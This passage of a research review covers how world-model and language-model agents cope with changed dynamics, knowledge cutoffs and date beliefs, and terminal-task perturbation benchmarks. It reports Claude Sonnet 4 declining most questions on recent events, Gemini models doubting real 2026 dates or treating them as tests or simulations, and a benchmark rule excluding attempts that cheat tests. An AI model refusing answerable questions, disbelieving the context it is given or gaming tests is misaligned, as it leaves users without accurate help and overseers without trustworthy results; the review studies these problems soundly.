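For these comparisons, Yang triggered the response at the known moment of change. A separate test used an automatic detector that compares the model's prediction error with its recent average every 100 frames. The detector adds up any excess beyond half a standard deviation and raises an alarm when the sum passes 8. If the error jumps to three standard deviations above average, each reading adds 2.5, so the alarm comes at the fourth reading. When gravity doubled, the detector caught the change within 200 to 1,000 frames in all three runs, without false alarms, and the agent recovered as well as it had when Yang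 triggered the response. Yang reports no such test for the weakened motors.

The average moves with recent readings so that the agent's own learning does not set off the alarm, but this could also let a slow drift in the environment go undetected. Yang leaves gradual drift to future work.

### Updating the model during use

Other agents use their world model to plan as they act, a method called *model predictive control*. They generate many sequences of actions, predict where each would lead, carry out the first few actions of the best one, and then plan again. An outdated model harms such an agent by making it rank the candidate plans in the wrong order.

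In *JEPA-TTT*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared a frozen model with one that keeps learning. They used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the next latent state without reconstructing the image. They trained a model for each of four simulated tasks, then made two separate changes to each task's dynamics. In one task, a round pusher has to slide a T-shaped block onto a target, and one change made the pusher move at right angles to every command. In another, a robot arm began to carry out commands one step late and with its axes swapped. The goals and the images stayed the same.

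The adaptive agent compared each prediction with what happened next and adjusted the part of the model that predicts movement. It kept these adjustments between episodes. It received no rewards during use, and instead judged its imagined states with a reward predictor from the original training. Every 50 episodes, the researchers tested it on 100 separate episodes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the frozen agent's mean score was 0.267. The adaptive agent averaged 0.571 over 500 episodes, and its best scores averaged 0.678. It did better than the frozen agent after each of the eight changes.

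The frozen agent had averaged 0.679 before the changes, so the adaptive agent appears to have recovered fully on average, but results differed widely between tasks. In a task with a two-jointed arm, the score had been almost 1, and the adaptive agent reached at best 0.76 and 0.69 after the two changes. A model trained from the start on the new dynamics again scored almost 1, so the new dynamics themselves don't explain the shortfall. In the pushing task, the original score was 0.27, and the adaptive agent reached 0.49 and 0.62. Some of that gain came from more training, since another 500 episodes raised the score to 0.36 with no change in the dynamics.

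Keeping the adjustments between episodes was essential. In a matched comparison, an agent that kept them averaged 0.637, while one that reset to the original model at the start of each episode averaged 0.273, barely better than the frozen agent. In three of the four tasks, an episode lasts only 50 steps, which is too short to learn the new dynamics.

In *AdaJEPA*, Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that makes one small update to its world model before each new plan, using the five latest observed transitions. It restores the original model at the start of each episode. They tested the agent in a simulated maze where the moving object became five times lighter or met 20 times as much damping. Depending on the planning method, the agent succeeded in 76 to 82 percent of episodes without updates and 77 to 87 percent with the default form of AdaJEPA. The gains ranged from zero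 to 4.7 percentage points, which is small given the variation between runs.

AdaJEPA helped much more in mazes with new layouts, where its best version raised success from 53 to 79 percent with one planning method and from 49 to 71 percent with the other. It also nearly doubled success with blocks of unfamiliar shapes. But the new layouts and shapes are visible in the image, and walls still stop movement as they did in training. The tests mainly show that an agent can adjust to unfamiliar situations, which is different from detecting that familiar actions have new results.

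JEPA-TTT also relies on a stationarity assumption, that the dynamics change once and then stay fixed. Its buffer starts empty when the agent begins work, keeps all the data added after that, and is sampled evenly. After a second change, the buffer would hold stale data, as in Yang's experiment. Zhang and colleagues did not test a second change or a return to the original dynamics. They warn that continued updates may make the model worse at predicting the original dynamics.

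### Inferring what has changed

An agent that knows what kind of change to expect may need to learn only a few numbers. *ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies faults that distort a robot's commands, such as a slipped joint that rotates every movement or a weak motor that shortens it. The paper's method, ACTUS, describes the distortion with four numbers for movement in a plane and six for movement in space.

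The world model stays frozen throughout. For any distortion, it can predict what the camera would show if the robot carried out the distorted command. ACTUS looks for the distortion that best explains what the camera actually showed. After a statistical test signals a fault, the agent makes a new plan and corrects each command in the opposite direction. For example, if the arm turns 10 degrees too far to the left, the agent aims 10 degrees further to the right.

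The size of the prediction error is a poor indicator of small faults. A weak motor moves the robot less, and the model predicts small movements more accurately, so the error may fall despite the fault. In these experiments, a detector based on error size did little better than chance on the weakest faults. ACTUS does better because it uses only the part of the error that such a distortion could produce. Yang's simpler detector was tested on a doubling of gravity, which is easier to detect.

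In the pushing task, the frozen agent's success rate fell from 87.3 percent without a fault to 65.0 percent with one. ACTUS raised it to 86.2 percent, about the same as the rate for an agent told the true distortion. In a harder task with a robot arm, ACTUS raised the success rate only from 37.8 to 43.2 percent, compared with 52.0 percent without a fault. Part of the loss in the arm task was unavoidable because some corrected commands exceeded the motors' limits. These results relied on evidence pooled from 50 episodes running in parallel. In a separate test on the arm task, a single robot needed up to sixteen successive episodes to get 86 percent of the benefit of knowing the true distortion.

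The researchers also tested ACTUS on a real robot arm after shifting its base joint by 10 degrees without the joint's own sensor registering the change. From camera images, ACTUS estimated the shift at 10.1 degrees and reduced the typical error in reaching a target from 36–38 millimetres to 3–5.5 millimetres, about the arm's normal variation between attempts. This is better evidence than a simulation, but the researchers chose the fault, and it was of a kind that ACTUS can represent.

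The standard version of ACTUS pools all its observations to estimate the fault, which makes sense if the fault is constant. When the motors gradually lost strength, this version raised success by 12.0 percentage points over the frozen agent. A version that allows the fault to change and gives recent observations more weight gained 26.6 points. An agent can therefore correct for one change and still perform much worse than it could because it assumes that nothing else will change.

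JEPA-TTT and AdaJEPA did much worse in this study than in their designers' own tests. In the pushing task, JEPA-TTT raised success only from 65.0 to 67.3 percent, and AdaJEPA lowered it to 62.7. Li and colleagues suggest that methods that adjust millions of parameters may fit a fault badly when they have only a few observations. ACTUS also had an advantage because every fault was a distortion of the kind it assumes. Several of the changes in the JEPA-TTT study, such as delayed commands and rotations that vary with position, are not distortions of that kind. Each method did best on changes chosen by its own designers, so these experiments give little evidence of how well the methods would handle a change that nobody had anticipated.

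### Frequent replanning and longer plans

Frequent replanning can hide a stale model. In a simple two-room navigation task in the ACTUS study, the frozen agent succeeded 75.2 percent of the time with faulty commands and 76.0 percent without them. The agent sees where it is after every few actions, so it can correct many errors before they matter. Good performance in such a task is therefore weak evidence that the agent's model is up to date.

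*AdaReP* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding when an agent can safely keep following an old plan. The method tracks the gap between the predicted and actual states and estimates how strongly small movements affect what happens next. It makes a new plan when the gap exceeds a limit, which shrinks as the gap or the sensitivity grows. A robot opening a door, for example, replans more often near the hinge, where a small hand movement turns the door a long way. On a real robot arm, AdaReP succeeded in 36 of 50 trials, compared with 34 for replanning at every step, while using the world model over 80 percent less often.

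AdaReP is designed to save computation. Its tests added noise to the agent's estimate of the current state or to its images, but did not change the dynamics. If the dynamics did change, a new plan would start from the correct state but still rely on the old model. Replanning more often would limit the damage but would not correct the model.

In *HaM-World* (2026), an agent that normally plans six steps ahead earned less reward on three of four tasks when it planned further ahead, up to 14 steps, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. The dynamics were the same as in training, so the errors came from imperfect learning, not an outdated model. The result fits the theory that prediction errors accumulate over a plan, but longer sequences of actions are also harder to search, which may explain part of the drop in reward.

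A model that predicts the next step more accurately does not necessarily produce better long plans. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) reproduced an earlier study of LeWorldModel, the JEPA model used in the JEPA-TTT and ACTUS experiments. Singh compared three trained versions of the model in the two-room task, again with unchanged dynamics. In the table below, an error of 1 is as bad as predicting that nothing moves. The nearer goals were 25 frames away in the recorded data, and the distant goals were 100 frames away.

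| Error in predicting the next step | Success with nearer goals | Success with distant goals, 50 steps allowed | Success with distant goals, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |

The more accurate models planned better for nearer goals, but the least accurate model was by far the best for distant ones. With 50 steps allowed, the two more accurate models overshot so badly that they finished further from the goal, on average, than an agent that moved at random. Singh suggests that they may have committed too strongly to extreme actions, but did not test this. The least accurate model also received only one past frame as input while the others received three, so its lower accuracy may not be why it did better on distant goals. Each model was trained only once, and each success rate is based on only 50 episodes.

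This makes prediction error weaker evidence of planning ability. JEPA-TTT's updates reduced its prediction error under the new dynamics by 83 percent on average, but the evidence that it plans better comes from its planning scores. Those scores also depend on how the test is set up. When Singh changed how the goals were chosen and allowed three times as many steps, the success rate of one version of LeWorldModel on the same 50 starting episodes fell from 84 to 8 percent. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when the studies use the same model and task.

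The plans in all these experiments are short. JEPA-TTT plans 25 simulator steps ahead, carries out five actions and plans again. The purchasing agent, by contrast, may have to sign a contract in March for deliveries in November, and it cannot undo it when the first late delivery arrives. The experiments show that stale dynamics can ruin even short plans, but they do not measure the loss when an agent must commit months before it learns that it was wrong.

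### Adapting through context alone

An agent with frozen weights can still improve by using its history of actions and results, which is called *in-context reinforcement learning*. One method, algorithm distillation, trains a model on records of another program learning by trial and error. The model learns to imitate the improvement in those records, so on a new task it gets better as its own history grows.

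Run and Ding point out that many existing tests measure whether such an agent can learn an unfamiliar task or does better with a longer history. An agent could do both and still fail to abandon something it had learned earlier, so these tests do not show whether it can tell which parts of its history still apply after a change.

Tests of the HaM-World agent offer some evidence on how well an agent with frozen weights handles new dynamics. The agent keeps a running summary of its observations and actions, and the researchers tested it under 12 altered conditions. In a task where it spins an object with a finger, it normally scored 254. Halving the friction reduced this only to 243, but delaying its actions by two steps reduced it to 74. Removing the running summary made the agent much worse at this task even under normal conditions, so the experiment does not show how much the summary helps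 the agent adapt to new dynamics in particular.

Average reward can hide whether an agent recovers from a change in dynamics. Suppose the rules change after 80 of 100 episodes. One agent earns 10 per episode before the change and 2 per episode after it. Another earns 9 per episode before the change, nothing for the next five episodes, and 8 in each of the last 15. Both average 8.4, but only the second has adapted. If the new rules persist, its total reward will soon be far higher.

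Run and Ding therefore call for a broader set of measures. The table applies them to the purchasing agent.

| Measure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Performance over the agent's whole period of use | How its costs develop week by week, before and after each change |
| Recovery after a change | How many weeks it takes to order well again |
| Dynamic regret | How much more it spends than an agent that always follows the best policy for the current terms |
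| Sensitivity to stale context | How much worse it orders when outdated delivery records remain in its context |
| Usefulness of retrieval | Whether the old records it looks up improve its orders |
| Performance as changes become more frequent or harder to see | Whether it copes with monthly as well as yearly changes, and with unannounced as well as announced ones |

They also call for tests in which old conditions return. Such tests could be hard for the methods that did best after a single change, because Yang's agent discards its old experience and JEPA-TTT overwrites its old model.

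## Measuring what year language models take it to be

A language-model agent with frozen weights can account for changes since its training only if it has some idea of when its training data end and what today's date is. Researchers have measured both, and for many models neither question has a single answer.

### Why a model can have several cutoffs

The knowledge cutoff that a developer reports is usually the date when it stopped collecting training data, but the model's information on a given subject may be much older. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone et al., 2024) defines a model's *effective cutoff* for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that best matches what the model has learned. The paper gives the example of someone who asks a model with a reported cutoff of 2023 for tax advice, unaware that the model's knowledge of the tax code ends in 2022.

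One study estimated models' effective cutoffs using monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. It measured each model's *perplexity* on these versions, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the words of a text, and took the month with the lowest average perplexity as the effective cutoff. For three models trained on a data set with a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, the method correctly gave March 2020. But for RedPajama, whose training data included a copy from March 2023, it gave a date in 2019.

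Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for copies of the same pages and found two reasons why a model's knowledge can be older than its reported cutoff. New crawls of the web contain many old pages, and developers' attempts to remove duplicates miss near-identical copies of old versions, which can outnumber the latest one. A purchasing agent with a reported cutoff of December 2023 might therefore rely on freight prices that were already years old by then. The search is possible only if the training data are public. The team also tested closed models but could not verify those results, one of the researchers explains in *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), published by Ai2, which develops the open OLMo models.

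Outsiders cannot measure perplexity on many commercial models, but they can ask the models questions. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used a language model to draw about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, then selected 1,713 whose answers were hard to guess in advance. The same language model scored each tested model's answers from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searched for dates after which the average score dropped abruptly. The researchers compared these dates with the cutoff the developer reported and the one the model gave when asked.

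| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

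Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.25 on average for events before February 2023, 0.93 for events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 for later ones. Pęzik and colleagues call the dates when scores drop partial cutoffs and suggest that they may reflect separate phases of training. One reason to doubt this is that, in their own results, eleven models from nine companies have their first drop in the second half of February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have all ended a phase of training then. A shared source of web data, or harder questions after that date, would explain the coincidence better.

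A model's own answer is the least reliable of the three. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before its measured cutoff. That was the cutoff of OpenAI's much older GPT-3.5, so the model may have learned the date from text about earlier systems. Models also misjudge what they know about particular facts. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compares models' answers about 2,226 dated facts with their claims to know those facts, and distinguishes models that under-report their knowledge from those that overstate it.

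The measured dates have errors too. A model may decline to answer a question about a recent event even though its training data covered it. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47 percent of questions about the middle period and 95 percent of those about the last. The scoring model can also make mistakes. The boxer George Foreman died in March 2025, but on a question about the date of his death, the scoring model could give a high score to the answer that he "is still alive as of 2025", which has the right year but an outdated fact.

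*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests models whose developers left out all text after a chosen year. The models' prediction errors on descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 began to rise around their cutoff years. If such a model correctly answers a question about a later event, newer text must have leaked into its training data. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that no text leaked, because a model can also fail to recall events that were in its training data.

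### The verb-tense test

A model may treat a year other than its knowledge cutoff as the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues looked for evidence of this present year in the verb tenses a model predicts. For every year from 1950 to 2050, they gave the model a prompt such as "In 1960 there" and recorded the probabilities of the next word. They counted "was" and "were" as past tense, and "is", "are" and "will" as present or future. They then took the first year for which the present and future forms were together more probable than the past forms, which we can call the model's *tense year*.

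They tested 13 *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. On average, the tense year was 0.85 years from the end of the training data, while the perplexity method was off by 2.71 years. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years, although one model's answer of January 2029 accounted for more than half of the remaining error. The result also held for other sentences, including ones where the verb comes before the year, as in "The mood was celebratory in 2015".

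The tense year improves on the perplexity method almost entirely for newer models. For the five models whose data end in 2020, both methods were off by about half a year or less on average. For the other eight, the perplexity method was off by about four years and the tense year by about one. However, the perplexity method estimates which version of Wikipedia a model knows best, and Cheng and colleagues had already shown that this version can be much older than the newest training data. The four-year gap may therefore reflect what the models know of Wikipedia rather than an error. The tense year is the better estimate of when the data end, but it is a poor guide to how current a model's facts are.

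The tense year seems to come from simple patterns in the training text. The developers of OLMo 2 trained it first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, selected one, and both collections are public. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each tense directly followed phrases such as "In 2021 there" in samples of the two collections. They calculated a tense year from these counts as they would from a model's predictions, and got 2020 for the first collection and 2024 for the second. From the first training stage to the second, the tense year of the larger OLMo 2 model moved from 2022 to 2024, and that of the smaller one from 2021 to 2023.

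Two tests based on facts failed to recover the year. One replaced the year with an event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". The models still favored the past tense, even though those games took place in 2026, after their training data ends. The other test asked for the most recent holder of 18 titles and offices, such as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. Base models gave the answer that was right at their cutoff for only 4 percent of prompts, and a real but older answer for 81 percent. After training as assistants, they declined to answer 54 percent of the time and gave the right answer 25 percent of the time.

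The second result matters more for planning than the tense year. Text about earlier office holders has had longer to accumulate, so a model trained on text that names the latest one may still name a predecessor. An agent that relies on such facts may plan with information that was already out of date when its training ended.

### Asking for the year directly

The more obvious test is to ask the model what year it is. Van Adrichem and colleagues used ten wordings, such as "Today, the year is" for base models and "As of today, what is the year?" for assistants, and averaged the answers. Base models gave no consistent answer. The smaller OLMo 2 model, with about a billion parameters, averaged 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years. After *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example responses to users' requests, it answered 2023 every time. Later training changed this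 little.

To find out why, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on altered data. When they shifted every year in the examples by a fixed amount, the model's answer shifted by about the same amount. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still gave a consistent answer, but the answer was 2021. So learning to follow instructions was enough to make the model settle on one year, and the dates in the examples helped determine which year.

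The direct answer and the tense year come from different stages of training. They usually agree in a finished assistant because the data for both stages ends at about the same time, so it could easily seem that the model has one belief about the date.

### Evidence from inside the model

Van Adrichem and colleagues then looked at the *activations* of the larger OLMo 2 model, which has seven billion parameters. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes a text. For the verb-tense test, they searched for a single direction in the activations that encodes the year. They ran the model on two prompts, one with a past year and one with a future year, and copied the activation along that direction from one run into the other. If the direction controls the tense, copying from the future-year run should make the model continue "In 1960 there" with "will".

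They found such a direction at the last part of the year in the prompt, in layers 4 to 22. As a control, they copied activations along a random direction, which gave the predicted tense in only 14 percent of cases. The tense was not supposed to change in the same share of cases. A model with random weights gave no successes.

The direction represents the year in the prompt, in a form that later layers can use to select a tense. It does not seem to store the current year. In early layers, even copying activations from numbers in arithmetic problems, such as 1741 in "4 - 3 + 1741 is", succeeded over 90 percent of the time. The model's "now" may be just the point at which it switches to a different tense for numbers that look like years.

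For the direct question, the researchers switched off part of the model's computation at one word and a few layers at a time, then measured how much the probability of the first three digits of the year changed. The first word of the prompt was often the most influential, even when it had nothing to do with time. Which other words and layers were important varied with the wording. In similar tests of verb tense, the important words had consistently been the year itself and, in later layers, the final word.

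This suggests that the two tests rely on different mechanisms, but the evidence for the direct question is mostly a failure to find a consistent mechanism, and it comes from a single model. The attempts to change the two years are stronger evidence that they are separate.

### Trying to change the year

The researchers tried three ways of changing what year a model takes it to be. They stated the year in the *system prompt*, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. They fine-tuned models on data with shifted years. They also edited a small part of the weights, aiming each edit at either the direct answer or the verb tense. All these tests used versions of the smaller OLMo 2 model. The table shows how often each year matched the target exactly.

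| Method | Direct answer | Tense year |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the year, ordinary fine-tuning | 50.7% of 351 targets | 1.4% |
| Stating the year, after fine-tuning with a year in the system prompt | 94.6% of 351 targets | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Editing the weights for the direct answer | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Editing the weights for verb tense | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8, the rest within six years |

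No method reliably changed both years. Each weight edit changed the year it targeted and left the other nearly unchanged.

The figures of 94.6 and 1.7 percent are for target years from 1900 to 2250, and few real agents will need to act as if it were 1900. The tense year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so every success must have been for one of the twelve target years in that range. A rate of 1.7 percent means about six successes, or half of those twelve. Some may be coincidences, because the tense year was near 2023 to begin with, but when the prompt gave the year as 2029, the tense year was exactly 2029. These results show that a prompt cannot move the tense year by decades. They are much weaker evidence about whether a prompt can move it by the few years that usually separate a model's cutoff from its use.

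Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the test of stated years on nine other models, from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 families, and the results also varied widely. Qwen3.5-9B's direct answer was right for every target year, but its tense year was right for only 1.1 percent of them. For Qwen3.5-27B, the direct answer was also right for every target year, and the tense year for 53.3 percent. Gemma 3 27B scored only 29.6 percent on the direct answer and 25.6 percent on the tense year, so even the direct answer is not always right when the year is stated. Neither score improved steadily with model size.

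### What else a stated date changes

Many systems already put today's date in the system prompt, but a date can also affect answers that have nothing to do with time. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on tasks such as multiple-choice questions, mathematics and translation, changing only the date in the prompt and running every date in 2024. Accuracy differed between the best and worst dates by 2.5 percentage points on average for multiple-choice questions and by 7.75 points for mathematics.

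Comparing the best and worst of 366 dates exaggerates the effect of an ordinary change of date. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) instead compared pairs of dates between 2024 and 2026, mostly chosen at random. For a typical combination of model and test, 6.6 percent of answers switched between right and wrong, but accuracy changed by only 2.3 points because the switches largely cancelled out. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3 percent of answers. None of the eleven evaluation tools they examined keeps the date fixed by default.

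These changes look like noise. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no trend over the year and no date that raised scores for models in general. A date that raised or lowered one model's score relative to its average for the year moved another model's score in the same direction only 51 percent of the time. Rewording the system prompt had about as large an effect as changing the date.

Experiments on whether an agent takes the date into account can be hard to interpret. Suppose a purchasing agent orders from supplier A when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but calls the supplier before ordering when the prompt gives 2026. The agent may have inferred that the prices it knows are old, or the new date may have changed its output without any such inference. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to repeat the test with many dates and check whether the agent calls more often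 as the time since its training cutoff increases.

A stated date also doesn't separate a model's knowledge of events up to that date from its knowledge of later ones. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) gives the example of asking what year the Tokyo Olympics were scheduled for as of 2019. The correct answer is 2020, but a model may answer 2021, the year the games were postponed to. An agent working in the present has the reverse problem. It can infer from a date in the prompt that time has passed, but not what happened in that time.

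### Why Gemini doubts that it is 2026

Some models reject the date even when the prompt contains evidence for it. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* studies this in Gemini models (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). The researchers wrote 800 prompts that ask for summaries of documents dated 2026. A second model checked whether Gemini's reasoning or answer expressed doubt that the year was 2026. Such doubts may also explain some chatbots' denials of real news events.

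Google DeepMind's earlier post *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* had traced most of the safety-related traits it examined to the combination of initial training and supervised fine-tuning. To find out what in the fine-tuning data caused the disbelief, the researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the fine-tuning data of OLMo 3, a model without the trait, and varied only the responses it learned to imitate. The new model doubted the date when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but not when they came from OLMo's own data, where two other models had written them, so the responses were the main cause. When the researchers mixed the two sets at random, the disbelief rose smoothly with the share of responses from Gemini.

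They then looked at the 734 prompts for which at least one of the two responses mentioned a date.

| Responses to the 734 prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Does the model doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | OLMo's | Yes |
| OLMo's | Gemini's | No |
| None, because the prompts were left out | Gemini's | Yes, almost as much as with all of Gemini's responses |

Gemini's responses to about 7 percent of the prompts were enough to produce date disbelief, and replacing those responses removed it. But leaving the prompts out had almost no effect, so the other responses must also lead to disbelief unless better examples about dates counteract them. Google DeepMind suggests that the disbelief fits with the rest of Gemini's character, so a model that learns the character also learns the disbelief. Alternatively, milder examples may have escaped the filter. The experiment does not settle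 which explanation is right. The researchers also replaced the responses to 2,327 prompts where a response mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. This affected date disbelief no more than they expected from the number of responses replaced.

The year experiments on OLMo 2 show a similar pattern. Shifting the years in its fine-tuning data changed its direct answer about the year as intended, but when the years were removed, it still gave a definite answer, two years earlier. In both studies, developers could change how a model treated the date by showing it different examples, but removing the old ones was not enough.

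Google DeepMind selected date disbelief as a trait that Gemini has and other models lack. A commenter on its post questioned this after a quick test in which two of Google's Gemma models expressed disbelief, but not much more than Qwen3.5-27B did. This is weak evidence because the commenter gave no figures and did not have the original 800 prompts. It does fit Google DeepMind's results with Kimi and GLM, which it also used as sources of responses. The new model generally learned more disbelief when the model that wrote its responses showed more, so the trait varies in strength from model to model.

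Doubting the current date could be more harmful than not knowing it. An agent that does not know the date may still accept a new price list, but one that doubts the date may reject the list as an error or treat it as part of a test. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, a user of Google's developer tool reported that a model treated a 2026 date in a log as a bug. Google DeepMind's test measures only whether a model expresses doubt, but an agent could express doubt and still use the document correctly, or ignore the document without expressing any doubt.

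### From a year to a plan

None of these tests shows whether a model plans as if the world had stood still. Even when given the right date, an agent must work out how long ago its knowledge ends, recognize which facts could have changed since then, and act differently as a result. A purchasing agent can correctly give the year as 2026 and still budget with freight prices from 2023. An agent that wrongly takes the year to be 2023 could still avoid assuming a stationary world if it expects prices to change from month to month and checks them before every order.

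No published study seems to have tested whether the year implied by a model's verb tenses, or the year it gives when asked, affects how it plans. *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use* (2025) comes close by setting a date for an agent's search tool and studying the effect, but this changes what information the agent can find, not what year it assumes.

Research on simpler beliefs suggests caution, because a model can represent a fact correctly and still act against it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. From the model's activations before it began to reason, they could tell with 100 percent accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open, even in situations they had not used to develop the method.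 Yet it often chose poor moves. In three examples, it chose a direction despite correctly reporting that a wall blocked it.

Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's choices. Editing its activations had little effect, but inserting reasoning text from a different decision strongly redirected the model. If the same holds for dates, a date that an agent writes down as it reasons could matter more than the one its grammar implies. However, the study did not involve dates, and the grid's rules never changed.

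Some informal reports suggest that an assumed year affects what agents do. In *Can we make the agent aware of the current date?* (2025), a user of the coding assistant Cursor complained that it added "2024" to web searches during 2025. Another user, in *Cursor+Sonnet4 thinks it's 2024?* (2025), wrote that telling it the date seemed to help. Adding the previous year to a search can return outdated results, so the assumed year may limit what the agent learns about the present. But nobody ran a controlled comparison, and the agent may have added "2024" only because such searches often ended that way in the training data.

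Instructions can cause the same error. *Fix MCP search tools using outdated dates in date-range parameters* reports that models in the chat program chat-ui were filling in search dates from their training period. The cause was a prompt that told models to use the actual year for past events, "not today's year", which the models applied to all searches. The developers reworded the instruction and added the date in a format that models could copy directly. In *Kagi GLM 4.7 and Research Assistant mis-handle current date context* (2026), a user reported old years in searches even though the assistant's context contained the current date.

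An experimenter could use existing methods to test whether a model's plans depend more on the year it gives when asked or the year implied by its verb tenses. They could edit one copy of the model to change the first year and another copy to change the second, then give both copies and the original the same purchasing task and let each one easily check prices. If only the copy with the changed answer checked more or less often than the original, that would suggest the answer has more influence. The edited OLMo 2 models have only about a billion parameters, probably too few for such a task, so the edits would first have to work in a larger model.

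## Experiments that change the environment under language-model agents

Researchers have tested language-model agents, usually with frozen weights, by changing their environment and checking whether they still complete their tasks. These experiments take place in computer terminals, decision games and grid worlds. They test planning more directly than asking a model what year it is, because its answer is a poor guide to how it will plan.

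### Breaking an assumption behind a successful run

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied agents that type commands into a terminal to process files, repair software or train models. These agents rely on many things that their instructions never mention. For example, an agent may save a report in a directory called /workspace, assuming that it can write there. If the directory has become read-only, the save fails. The agent can still complete the task by restoring its write permission, but first it has to work out what went wrong.

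The researchers built a program called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection) that finds such assumptions and breaks them one at a time. It uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for every step:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
2. GPT-5.5 compares the attempts with a reference solution and lists the assumptions behind them, such as a writable directory, an installed program or a file format.
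3. It proposes changes that would each break one assumption. A change can affect what the agent sees, which tools it has, what it has permission to do, or what its commands do.
4. It builds the changed environment and writes a new solution. AGNI keeps the change only if the new solution passes the task's automatic tests and the original solution fails them.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times. At least one attempt must succeed, every success must involve dealing with the change, and no attempt may cheat the tests.

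The researchers then compared agents under three conditions.

| Condition | What the agent reads | The directory |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The task | Writable |
| Changed | The task | Read-only |
| Changed and disclosed | The task and a note that /workspace is read-only | Read-only |

The note describes the change but gives no advice on handling it. The *adaptation gap* is the success rate in the original condition minus the rate in the changed one. If an agent succeeds in 80 percent of original runs, 50 percent of changed runs and 70 percent of runs with disclosure, the gap is 30 percentage points, and disclosure recovers two thirds of it.

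### How much success the changes cost

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on 345 pairs of original and changed tasks from three collections. Each model attempted each version of a task five times. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded in the original environment, followed by the percentage that succeeded in the changed one.

| Model | Endless Terminals (140 pairs) | TB-Lite (118 pairs) | Terminal-Bench 2 (87 pairs) |
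|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
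| Mean | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks than on the originals in every collection. A model's success on the original tasks did not reliably predict its success on the changed ones. On Endless Terminals, for example, GPT-5.4-mini was 5 points ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash before the changes and 12 points behind it afterwards.

Comparing drops in score can mislead when models start from different levels. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 lost 14 points and GPT-5.4-mini lost 29. But Mistral-Large-3 started at only 21 points, so it lost two thirds of its successes, while GPT-5.4-mini lost about two fifths.

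AGNI took the assumptions from GPT-5.5's runs, but the other models made mostly the same assumptions. In each collection, every model ran into the changed part of the environment in at least 90 percent of its attempts, and few successful attempts avoided it. Different models seem to have learned similar expectations about how a computer is set up.

More reasoning helped some models but not others. GPT-5.4-mini's gap on Endless Terminals was 44 points when it reasoned briefly before each command and 33 points when it reasoned at length. Kimi-2.6's gap was slightly larger at high reasoning effort than at low reasoning effort.

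None of these figures estimates how often agents fail after ordinary software changes. AGNI excludes every change that leaves the original solution working, and many real changes would leave it working.

### Noticing a change and acting on it

The researchers tried disclosing the change only on the Endless Terminals tasks, where it recovered 71.7 percent of the gap on average (59.2 to 82.1 percent, depending on the model). Most of the loss therefore came from not knowing about the change in advance. The rest remained even when the agent knew, so the changed tasks were also somewhat harder in themselves.

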